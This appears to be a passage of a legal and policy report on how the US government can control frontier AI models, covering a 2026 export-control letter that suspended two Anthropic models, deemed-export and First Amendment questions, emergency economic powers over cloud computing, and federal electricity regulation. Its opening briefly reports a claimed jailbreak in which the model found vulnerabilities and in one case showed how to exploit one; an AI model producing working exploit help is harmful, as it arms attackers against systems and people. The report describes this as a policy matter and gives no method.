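Within days, officials learned of a possible jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safeguards. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) collects press reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the problem. It also cites reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told Anthropic's Dario Amodei that the National Security Agency had verified the jailbreak. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the method could make a cyber weapon work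 and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

Anthropic gave a very different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the method mostly consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. A column on the episode by Steptoe, a law firm, adds that in one case the model also showed how to exploit a flaw. The government hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account of the danger is more accurate.

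Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required a license before Anthropic could export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, but he didn't explain how.

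Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firms HSF Kramer and Spencer Fane. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Knowing a user's location wouldn't have been enough, because under the letter a French student in Boston was a foreign person and an American in Paris was not. Lutnick hadn't told Anthropic to stop serving Americans, but the company couldn't distinguish them from other users that evening, so it disabled both models for everyone.

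More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter that weekend asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's staff met officials almost daily. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to organizations on an attached list, including their foreign employees. The list had more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable.

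Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring public access the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce therefore obtained promises about future models through a letter that covered only two existing ones. It reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

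### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this provision before. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a license for any item subject to the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk that it will be diverted to military intelligence in certain countries.

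To justify the letter, the government would have to show that the models were technology or software it could control, that using them over the internet "released" that technology, that a release to a foreign person counts as an export, and that the provisions Lutnick cited allowed a worldwide restriction.

#### The models as technology

The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item. A model's weights fit this definition reasonably well, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Section 744.22(b) covers items that aren't on the control list, so the government didn't need the Diffusion Rule's abandoned control on weights.

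But Lutnick's letter referred to the models, not specifically to their weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this as the first attempt to treat a model itself as controlled technology, and notes that Lutnick didn't identify any item the models were needed to develop, produce or use. This may be only a drafting problem if "model" means the weights, but the government's argument is much weaker if it means the service that customers use.

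Anthropic might also have relied on an exception for published software. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this a "plausible out" because the exception covers widely disseminated software. But Anthropic had offered the public a service without publishing the weights that run it. The exception fits an open-weight model, which anyone can download, much better than it fits Fable 5.

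#### Access as a release

Under BIS's regulations, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals controlled technology or source code, or receives the technology or code in speech or writing. When BIS adopted this definition in 2016, it explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" isn't necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access isn't one. A Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer but doesn't see the model's weights, source code or design. The industry had also long relied on BIS's older opinions that cloud services were outside the export rules.

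The export rules for ordinary software also weaken the government's case. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into object code, which a computer runs. Giving a foreigner in the United States controlled source code can be an export, but giving him object code isn't, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. A Fable 5 user receives less than object code, because he doesn't get a copy of the program.

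Commerce's best reply involves distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that foreign laboratories copy its models' abilities this way. Someone who distilled Fable 5 on a large scale would arguably obtain something close to the technology. The Harvard essay answers that the possibility of distillation shouldn't make access controlled, since the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make object code controlled. Distillation would also better justify restricting users who send millions of suspicious questions than restricting someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet.

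The government could argue instead that some of the model's answers are controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests that information needed to carry out a cyberattack might qualify, because the regulations cover certain equipment and software for such attacks. This argument avoids the difficulty over release, since a user plainly receives an answer. It would support a license requirement for dangerous answers, or for a model whose safeguards couldn't stop them. But the Harvard essay notes that Lutnick restricted the models without naming any controlled item their answers might relate to. The government would have to show that the risk of some controlled answers justified blocking all the harmless ones.

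#### Foreign persons inside the United States

This is the government's strongest point, because the Act explicitly covers deemed exports and the regulations treat them as exports to the foreign person's own country. If a Canadian engineer in San Francisco opens controlled source code on a colleague's screen, the employer may need the same license it would need to send the code to Canada. U.S. citizens, permanent residents and some refugees do not count as foreign persons.

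BIS could therefore probably regulate access to the weights by Anthropic's foreign employees, as well as any shipment of the weights abroad. If a cloud company ran a copy of Fable 5 in a foreign data center, that copy would have been an ordinary export. But the rule on deemed exports doesn't cover ordinary customers unless using the model counts as a release.

#### Military intelligence and the worldwide ban

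BIS had some basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, given what Anthropic had said about Mythos's hacking abilities. According to Semafor, officials also worried that a partner with access to Mythos was too close to China. But section 744.22 concerns particular countries, so a ban on customers in Canada or Japan needs more explanation. Commerce could say that Chinese agents might pose as customers from anywhere. That is a reasonable concern, but the same reasoning would let BIS use a provision about a few countries to restrict trade with all of them.

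Section 4817 has no such list of countries, and it explicitly mentions informing a person that a license is required as a kind of interim control, which helps Commerce. But Congress provided those controls for technologies that officials have identified through an interagency process with public notice and comment, and nothing suggests that Commerce completed that process for the two models. Section 4817 therefore appears to require steps that Commerce skipped, and the other provision covers too few countries to support the letter easily.

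A ban on exporting the weights, or on showing them to foreign staff without a license, would probably have survived a lawsuit. The ban on ordinary use by foreigners was much less likely to survive, though the *Esquel* standard would have given Commerce a chance. BIS could fairly easily remove one obstacle to such a ban by rewriting its 2016 definition of "release", but the new definition would still have to fit within the Act.

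### Code, weights and the First Amendment

The First Amendment protects Americans' right to publish and receive information, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that require official permission before speaking. Export licenses raised this issue in the 1990s, when the government used them to restrict encryption software.

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student at Berkeley, and the State Department told him he needed a license to publish it. He sued in 1995. A federal judge in California agreed with him that source code is speech, and in 1999 an appeals court panel ruled two to one that the licensing rules, by then administered by Commerce, were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision, and didn't provide for adequate review in court.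 The panel reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, and it didn't decide whether object code had the same protection. The full court then withdrew the panel's decision so that it could rehear the case, which means *Bernstein* is influential but not binding. Commerce relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

Other courts allowed the government more control over code. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a judge in Washington upheld the government's refusal to allow the export of a disk of encryption code, although it had allowed the export of a book containing the same code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that a less demanding test applies when the government regulates what the code does. Under that test, the government must show an important interest unrelated to suppressing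 ideas and must not restrict much more speech than necessary.

Weights are harder to treat as speech. People can publish, study and learn from them, and they reflect many choices by the developer about how a model should answer. But no one writes the individual numbers or can read an idea in them directly, and their main use is to make a computer do something. In these respects they resemble object code more than the program Bernstein wanted to publish. The courts haven't decided whether weights are speech, or whether a chatbot's answers are. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's answers as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide.

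American users might have had a better First Amendment claim than Anthropic. They lost a source of information they had paid for, and the letter set no deadline or standard for restoring access, a problem similar to the one the *Bernstein* panel had criticized. The government would answer that it had restricted only foreigners and that its target was a hacking tool, not an idea. Even under the less demanding test, it would have to explain why stopping one kind of cyber misuse required restricting every foreigner's use of the model for translation, medicine and everything else.

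### Congress and the lawsuit

On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and notice process for emerging technologies, whether other public models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic had to do to get the restriction lifted. They wanted answers by June 26.

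Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, testified at a House hearing in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but BIS doesn't need their formal agreement to impose a license requirement by letter. Kessler said Commerce had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon, and named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the office that makes such assessments. He didn't describe a test that other developers could apply to their own models. When Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

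His answer on interagency review is convincing for section 744.22, which requires only that BIS find a risk, but less so for section 4817, because Congress gave other departments a role in identifying the technologies that BIS can control under that section.

Anthropic did not sue, but its customer Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, filed a complaint in federal court in Washington on June 23. Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that Lutnick had exceeded his authority under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also invoked the emergency statute's exception for informational materials.

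Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, apparently before any judge had ruled on its legality. The government can now argue that the case is moot because there is nothing left to vacate. Legion can answer that Commerce has kept the right to impose the same restriction again, and courts are often reluctant to dismiss a case when the defendant can resume what it was doing. If the judge does dismiss it, Commerce will be able to send a similar letter with no ruling against the first one.

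### From models to training runs and clusters

A letter could not stop the domestic training run, which isn't an export, but BIS could use one to require a license before foreign engineers saw the training code or the partly trained weights. Its legal argument would be stronger than it was for restricting Anthropic's customers, since an engineer can inspect and copy the code and weights. BIS would still need a valid reason, and a fear of Chinese military intelligence wouldn't easily justify excluding a Canadian engineer. A team that lost a large share of its engineers this way might take much longer to finish the run.

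The commercial threat could matter more than the staffing problem. A developer pays for a run of 10^27 operations because it expects to sell access to the resulting model. Commerce removed two finished models from the American market in one evening by restricting only foreigners' access, so a developer might now consult officials before starting an expensive run. But Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say it may collect users' citizenship. If Anthropic can reliably verify citizenship next time, it could comply with a similar letter and keep serving Americans.

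The legal theory Lutnick used against Anthropic doesn't fit rented computing clusters well. The deemed export rule covers only technology and source code, and a foreign customer who rents chips in Virginia gets computing time without learning how to make the chips. BIS would do better to use its power over US persons who support foreign military intelligence or weapons programs. Under section 744.6(c) of the regulations, it can inform an American cloud company that serving a particular customer risks supporting such a program and requires a license. BIS wouldn't have to prove that the company knew what the customer was doing, but it would need a real connection to one of the prohibited purposes. This power therefore wouldn't cover a foreign company training an ordinary commercial model, however large.

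BIS could use a letter in the established way, telling an American chip designer to stop deliveries to the overseas data center the same day. It could also require a license for spare parts and software updates that are subject to the export regulations, which might make the installed chips harder to maintain.

A letter can bind a company in hours, but a competitor could keep selling an equally capable model until it received its own letter. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary classification for models with specified abilities, using a control list category reserved for items it hasn't yet classified permanently. Every American developer would then know in advance which models needed a license, and BIS would have to state publicly what it considered dangerous.

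## Emergency powers over foreign transactions

Export controls mostly don't cover a foreign company that rents chips in Virginia, because the chips never leave the country. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) can cover such a rental, because it lets the president control dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest, even when the property stays on American soil. Most US sanctions are based on IEEPA. The president can't use it on a deal that involves no foreigner.

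### How the Act works

The president must first determine that the country's security, foreign policy or economy faces an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. He must then declare a national emergency over that threat. The emergency lapses unless he renews it each year. He can use the resulting powers only to deal with that threat, and a new threat requires a new declaration.

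Presidents have found these conditions easy to meet. The Institute for Law & AI reported in 2024 that IEEPA was the only or main statute behind 65 of the 71 emergencies declared since 1976. Judges rarely question whether an emergency is real, and the government argued in the 2026 tariff case that courts had no power to review the question.

Once the president has declared the emergency, he can "investigate", "regulate", "direct and compel" or "prohibit" many activities, including acquiring, using, importing and exporting property, if a foreign country or one of its nationals has "any interest" in that property. He can act through "instructions, licenses, or otherwise", and can make anyone keep records of the transactions and report on them under oath. So where a foreign interest exists, he could demand reports on computing, require a license for it, or ban it. He can also freeze property,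 but he can't take ownership of it unless the United States is fighting or under attack. Willful violations carry the same maximum criminal penalties as those under the Export Control Reform Act.

The Act can bind companies quickly. When the Treasury Department puts a company on its sanctions list, Americans must stop dealing with it that day and freeze any of its property they hold. Treasury's restrictions on Russia already cover certain "cloud-based services", according to the Harvard Law Review essay on Fable 5. Treasury has also used IEEPA to write a rule with a training threshold, which from January 2025 barred Americans from many investments in Chinese companies developing models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

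### Checking the customers of cloud companies

Presidents have made one direct attempt to use the Act to regulate computing inside the United States. On January 19, 2021, his last full day in office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to write a know-your-customer rule for cloud companies. The order responded to foreign hackers who were renting American servers to steal data or spy, then moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. It relied on an emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015.

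Under Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, cloud companies would also have to tell Commerce when a foreign customer used their chips to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. They would have to make their foreign resellers check customers' identities and report such training.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 29, 2024) proposed a rule to carry out both orders. Each American cloud company would need a program to find out which of its customers were foreign and verify their identities. It would collect details such as names, addresses, means of payment and internet addresses. According to industry comments, companies at the time normally asked for little more than an email address and a way to pay. A company with a good enough program against abuse could ask for an exemption from the identity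 checks.

Commerce would also be able, after an investigation, to ban or set conditions on accounts held by a foreign person who had repeatedly used American cloud services for cyberattacks. It could do the same to customers from a whole country if many people there were misusing these services. Training a powerful model would not by itself allow Commerce to take either measure.

A cloud company would have to report a deal with a foreign person if it knew the deal could let that person train a covered model. The report would name the customer and disclose the training run. BIS did not settle how large the model had to be. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the definition could include every sufficiently large model, since the Commerce Secretary would choose the technical conditions later. Until then, Biden's order set a provisional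 test that combined its computing thresholds for American developers and clusters.

A cloud company usually can't see what its customer is computing, but it knows how many chips the customer rents and for how long. At 40 percent of full speed, 10,000 H100s need more than nine months to complete 10^26 operations, so the company could rule out most customers from billing records alone. To avoid a report, a customer could split its training among several companies, each of which would see only part of it. Some commenters argued that skilled hackers would similarly get around the identity checks. Others feared that honest foreign customers would move to foreign cloud companies.

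#### Three years to a proposal

BIS took 1,105 days to get from Trump's order to a proposed rule.

| Date | Event | Days since Trump's order |
|---|---|---|
| January 19, 2021 | Trump signs Executive Order 13984 | 0 |
| September 24, 2021 | Commerce asks the public how to write the rule | 248 |
| October 30, 2023 | Biden adds reports on AI training | 1,014 |
| January 29, 2024 | BIS publishes the proposed rule | 1,105 |
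| April 29, 2024 | Public comments close | 1,196 |

Trump's instructions caused part of the delay. IEEPA doesn't require notice and comment, and agencies often issue sanctions rules without it under the exception for foreign affairs. But Trump had ordered Commerce to propose the rule for public comment. He left office the next day, leaving the next administration to carry out the order. Commerce added another round of comment by asking for advice before drafting the rule. It received only 21 comments, but commenters raised difficult questions about cost, European privacy law and which cloud services to include.

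The office responsible was also new to the work. It handles the security of technology supply chains, which the Bureau of Industry and Security says became part of its mission only in 2022. The National Law Review notes that the proposal would have amended the regulations this office was already using to screen foreign technology.

Still, the rule seems to have been delayed mainly because nobody in charge was in a hurry. Biden gave Commerce 90 days to propose the AI reporting requirement, and BIS published the whole proposal, including the customer checks, on day 91. A president who wanted customer checks quickly could order an interim final rule and set a similar deadline.

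BIS has proposed the rule but not made it final, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. When Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, he removed the instruction to collect reports on AI training but left his own 2021 order in place. Commerce could therefore still finish the identity checks. To bring back the AI reports, the president would be safer issuing a new order, which he could do in a day.

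### Keeping foreign technology out

Trump created a related power in May 2019 with Executive Order 13873, which declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' ability to exploit weaknesses in American information and communications technology. The order lets the Commerce Department block the purchase, import, installation or use of such technology if a foreign adversary, such as China or Russia, owns, controls or directs the supplier and the transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk.

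Commerce used this power in January 2025 to restrict connected cars, which exchange data with outside networks. It feared that a foreign government could use Chinese or Russian systems in these cars to collect data on Americans or take control of the cars. The rule bans certain software linked to the two countries starting with the 2027 model year, and certain hardware starting with the 2030 model year. Commerce finished the rule less than 11 months after first asking for comments, so the same office can work much faster than it did on cloud customers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket* (2026) lists import restrictions on connected vehicles among the department's rules.

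The order can apply to activity inside the United States. The car rule, for instance, also stops manufacturers under Chinese control from selling certain cars they build in America. But whether the order applies depends on who supplies the technology. A US developer that trains on Nvidia chips made in Taiwan isn't using an adversary's technology, however dangerous its model may be.

Commerce could probably order a data center to remove Chinese network switches, or forbid American companies to use a Chinese AI model. Removing the switches might delay a training run, but the developer could buy others and continue. The Harvard essay finds the executive order a poor basis for restricting foreigners' access to Anthropic's models, because Trump designed it to control what comes into the country.

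### The exception for information

Unlike the export statute, IEEPA has an exception for information. The Berman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1988 and widened in 1994, bars the president from using IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news feeds. A separate exception protects personal communications that don't transfer anything of value.

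#### The TikTok rulings

Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok failed because of the exception. In August 2020 he used IEEPA and the supply-chain emergency to prohibit dealings with TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance. Commerce then barred app stores from offering TikTok starting in September, and American companies from hosting its data or carrying its traffic starting in November. The government argued that it was restricting business services, not speech, to keep Americans' data from the Chinese government.

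In *TikTok v. Trump*, Judge Carl Nichols of the federal district court in Washington blocked the download ban on September 27, hours before it was due to start. He found that the videos, photographs and other content users shared were probably informational materials. Commerce's ban would indirectly stop people from exchanging them, and Congress had forbidden indirect restrictions as well as direct ones. He also thought the ban would probably restrict personal communications. In *Marland v. Trump*, three people who earned money from their TikTok videos won an injunction in Pennsylvania on October 30. The judge there compared their videos to the films and photographs on Congress's list. In December, Nichols blocked the remaining restrictions, including the one on hosting.

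These were preliminary rulings by trial judges. Biden revoked the ban in June 2021, before an appeals court had decided whether the rulings were correct. Congress later passed a separate law against TikTok. The Supreme Court upheld that law against a First Amendment challenge in 2025 and did not have to interpret IEEPA.

#### Answers, weights and rented chips

A model's answers fit the exception well because they are text, images or computer code, which foreign customers receive much as they would a newspaper article. Legion LegalTech argued in its lawsuit over Fable 5 that the exception covers the model as well as its outputs. The government's best reply is that Treasury's sanctions regulations protect only materials that already exist when the parties make their deal, and a chatbot writes its answer after the customer asks for it. But Congress didn't put that condition in the statute, and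 since the *Loper Bright* decision, judges no longer have to defer to Treasury's interpretation.

Weights are harder to classify. They already exist as a file, so they meet Treasury's condition, and Congress protected information in any format. But the doubts about treating weights as speech apply here too, and the Institute was unsure whether the exception covers sending weights abroad. The exception also excludes some exports controlled for national security reasons, so the answer might depend on whether BIS put weights back on its control list. Once a developer has published weights, a law about transactions has little to regulate, because people can use open-source software without a transaction, as Massey (2025) observes in *AI Foundation Models and National Security*.

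The exception is least likely to cover rented computing. A customer who rents 10,000 chips is paying for the use of machines. Treasury's sanctions regulations already exclude leased telecommunications capacity from the exception, even though customers use it to send information. A foreign developer could cite the TikTok cases, in which judges blocked a ban on hosting, which is also a cloud service. But that ban would have closed a platform that exists to let people exchange videos. Ending a training run would not stop the developer from exchanging information in other ways. An identity check would interfere even less, because the customer could still send and receive whatever it liked.

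### What the tariff ruling means for computing

The tariff case, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, is the best recent evidence of how judges will read the Act. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits and imposed tariffs to deal with them. He put a 25 percent duty on most Canadian and Mexican goods, 10 percent on most Chinese goods, and later at least 10 percent on imports from every trading partner. At one point the total on most Chinese goods was 145 percent. Small businesses and 12 states sued.

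The U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three for the tariffs' challengers, holding that a power to "regulate" imports doesn't include a power to tax them. Lower courts had ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but paused their own rulings, so the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court decided (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A cloud company that challenged a new rule might likewise have to obey it for a year before winning.

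Lawyers can read the decision narrowly or broadly. The narrow reading is that it concerns taxes. Paul, Weiss's *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* describes the core of the opinion as a distinction between the president's power to regulate imports and Congress's power to tax. Chief Justice Roberts supported this reading when he declined to define the outer limits of "regulate". He also listed actions the Act clearly allows, such as blocking imports, prohibiting transactions and controlling Americans who engage in foreign commerce.

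On this reading, the know-your-customer rule is safe because Commerce would be using the power to "investigate", and Congress explicitly authorized reports. A license requirement for foreign cloud customers would also be fairly safe, because the Act mentions licenses and lets the president prohibit transactions outright. A 10 percent charge on foreign customers' cloud bills would not be safe, because it would look very much like a tariff.

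The broad reading concerns how much power a president can find in a few general words. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Learning Resources and the limits of the foreign affairs paradigm* argues that the deeper significance of the case is the Court's refusal to read a statute more broadly in a foreign-affairs setting. The institute is a think tank that campaigns against regulation, but Roberts's opinion offers some support for its argument. Under the major questions doctrine, he counted against the tariffs their enormous economic stakes and the fact that no president had used IEEPA that way in nearly 50 years. Both points would apply to a licensing system for all large training runs.

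But only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. The three dissenters, Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito, read the Act broadly enough to allow tariffs and would probably accept licenses for foreign cloud customers. The rest of the majority preferred an ordinary reading of the Act, which favors the government when it wants to investigate or prohibit a foreign transaction. Even Gorsuch noted that the Act lets the president stop imports altogether, a harsher measure than a tariff.

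The narrow reading is therefore the better guide to rules about real foreign customers. The broad reading matters more if the president tries to control an American company's AI training on the basis of a minor foreign connection.

### Foreign money in an American developer

Such connections are common. MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, invested in OpenAI in 2024, and American developers sell access to their models around the world. Suppose a foreign government's fund owns 5 percent of a US developer that is about to start a run of 10^27 operations in Texas, and the president wants to use that stake to stop the run.

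The president's lawyers would begin with the words "any interest", which courts have interpreted broadly. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), Treasury had frozen the assets of an Illinois charity while investigating its possible links to terrorism. The charity argued that it was an American corporation and owned the money itself. A federal appeals court upheld the freeze, reasoning that the foreigners who would benefit from the money had an interest in it, and that this mattered more than who held legal title.

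The developer would answer that a shareholder owns shares, not the company's chips. The president could freeze the fund's shares, block its dividends or forbid it to invest more, but none of this would stop the training. A court that accepted a 5 percent shareholding as an interest in everything the company owned would make the foreign requirement almost meaningless, because nearly every large American company has some foreign shareholders. Judges who follow Roberts's approach would expect Congress to have granted such a broad power much more clearly.

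The fund's stake also doesn't show a foreign threat. If the president fears the model because it could help Americans make biological weapons, the source of the danger is in Texas, regardless of who owns 5 percent of the developer. In *Global Relief*, the foreign interest and the suspected threat were connected, because Treasury feared that the charity's money would reach terrorists abroad. The president could instead declare an emergency over foreign spies stealing American models, which is a foreign threat. He would then have to explain how stopping the run would "deal with" that threat, when he could require better security instead.

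The trade court that first heard the tariff case held that the tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China didn't "deal with" drug smuggling, because they only put pressure on those governments to act. The Supreme Court didn't decide that point. If other courts adopt the trade court's reading, the president will find it hard to restrict a company's AI training in order to pressure its investors.

The president could also use developers' foreign sales as leverage. A contract to sell a foreign customer access to a model is plainly a transaction in which a foreigner has an interest, so he could forbid it or attach conditions. The Institute suggested that the government might require American developers to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad. A developer that earned a third of its income overseas might well test its model to protect those sales, but it could also refuse and serve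 only Americans. The president couldn't restrict the sales at all if the model's answers are informational materials, so the plan depends on the least settled part of that exception.

The president's textual argument is strongest when a foreigner has a direct stake in the computing. A foreign fund might own part of the data center, or a foreign bank might have lent money against the chips and be entitled to seize them if the developer defaults. The foreigner would then have an interest in the chips, and the Act lets the president prohibit the "use" of such property. He would still need a foreign threat that stopping the run would address. The developer might try to escape the prohibition by buying the foreigner out, but it would need a license if the president had already frozen the stake.

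### The test cases

IEEPA does not cover the domestic training run, which has no foreign customer or investor. Congress passed IEEPA partly because presidents had stretched an older law, the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, far beyond its original purpose. Congress left the older law's power over purely domestic transactions out of IEEPA.

The president might still have some influence over the developer's next purchase of chips. Chips from a Taiwanese factory are imports, and after *Learning Resources* he can still block imports, though he can't tax them. He might therefore require a license to import advanced chips and make buyers report their training runs. Nobody has tried this. He would have to identify a foreign threat that the license addressed, and a developer that already had its chips could ignore the scheme.

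IEEPA is the best fit for the rented cluster because the customer is foreign, the cloud company is American, and their contract is the kind of transaction Congress described. The government could require the cloud company to identify the customer and report the run of 10^27 operations, or forbid it to rent out the chips without a license. BIS's November 2026 chip rule, by contrast, covers only data centers abroad. A sanctions listing could end a customer's access in a day, while a rule for the whole industry would take months at best. The government would need to tie either measure to a foreign threat. That would be easy for a Chinese company linked to hackers and much harder for a Japanese carmaker, although even the carmaker would probably have to accept an identity check.

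The president's power over an overseas data center depends on Americans' dealings with it. If a US cloud company owns the center directly, he can regulate it much as he would a center in Virginia. If a Malaysian company owns it, he can't order that company to stop a customer's training run. But he can put the company on the sanctions list if its conduct falls within a declared emergency, for example because it knowingly helped foreign hackers. American firms would then have to stop supplying chips, software and repairs, and most banks would refuse to handle its dollar payments. Many companies would give up a customer to avoid that. The chips already installed would still run for as long as the owner could maintain them and find customers willing to deal with a sanctioned company.

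## Federal powers over electricity for data centers

A large AI cluster can use as much electricity as a city, and most developers buy it from a grid that federal and state officials regulate. Unlike export controls and IEEPA, federal electricity law doesn't require a foreign connection, so it can affect an American company that trains its own models in the United States. But Congress wrote it to keep electricity reliable and fairly priced, and an official using it against a dangerous model would have to act within that purpose.

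### Who controls the grid

The Federal Power Act of 1935 divides authority over electricity between the federal government and the states. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale sales, in which the buyer resells the electricity, and transmission between states. States regulate retail sales to final customers, including data centers, and decide where companies can build.

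In much of the country, a regional operator runs the transmission network under a tariff, a set of prices and terms that FERC must approve. The largest operator, PJM Interconnection, covers all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, including the large concentration of data centers in northern Virginia. Most of Texas has its own grid with few links to neighboring grids. State regulators and the grid operator, ERCOT, do most of what FERC does elsewhere.

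The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a private nonprofit, writes mandatory technical standards for the grid. FERC approves the standards and can enforce them with penalties of more than $1 million a day. It can order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject but can't write one itself. The standards apply to owners, operators and "users" of the high-voltage grid. A large data center could count as a user, although NERC has mostly regulated utilities, power plants and grid operators.

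NERC worries about data centers partly because they can disconnect from the grid without warning. In July 2024 a power line fault in northern Virginia caused about 60 of them to switch to backup power. About 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand vanished within seconds, and operators had to cut generation quickly to keep the system stable. In September 2025 NERC sent the industry an alert on how to study, connect and operate large loads. Companies that receive this kind of alert must report what they have done about it, but they don't have to follow its recommendations. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) also cites NERC's March 2026 review of gaps in its standards and a draft guideline NERC published that May, neither of which is a binding standard.

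The Energy Department has the emergency powers, in addition to its share of the energy powers under the Defense Production Act.

### How far the president can direct FERC

Congress made FERC independent of the president. Commissioners serve five-year terms, no more than three can belong to the same party, and by statute the president can remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Energy Secretary can propose a rule to FERC under section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act and set a reasonable deadline for a decision, but FERC decides whether to adopt it. In 2017 Energy Secretary Rick Perry used section 403 to propose extra payments for coal and nuclear plants. FERC rejected the proposal unanimously, although Trump had appointed four of its five members.

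The Supreme Court greatly weakened this independence on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission despite a similar limit on removal. Six justices held that the limit was unconstitutional because the commission exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to set such limits.

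The Court ruled only on the Federal Trade Commission, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) names FERC among the agencies whose removal protections now appear to be on "precarious legal footing". Like the FTC, FERC writes binding rules and decides cases, so it would be hard to justify treating it differently. The same day, the Court let the Federal Reserve's governors keep their protection because of the bank's distinct history, but that argument would be difficult to make for FERC.

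A president can therefore probably dismiss commissioners who refuse to carry out his policy, but he can't issue FERC's orders himself. FERC needs three members present to act, and the Senate must confirm replacements, so a president who removed three commissioners at once could leave it unable to act. Resignations left it without a quorum for six months in 2017. A more obedient commission would still be bound by the same statute, and courts would still decide for themselves what the statute allows.

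### The large-load proceeding

A large load is an electricity customer so big that connecting it affects the transmission network. On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright used section 403 to direct FERC to consider national rules for connecting such customers. His proposal generally covered loads above 20 MW and was meant to connect them faster, not to restrain AI. In *Docket No. RM26-4-000*, FERC asked the public whether customers willing to reduce their use could get their connection studies within 60 days, and whether large loads should pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need.

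| Date | Event | Days since Wright's direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 23, 2025 | Wright sends FERC his proposal | 0 |
| December 18, 2025 | FERC orders PJM to offer new services for loads next to power plants | 56 |
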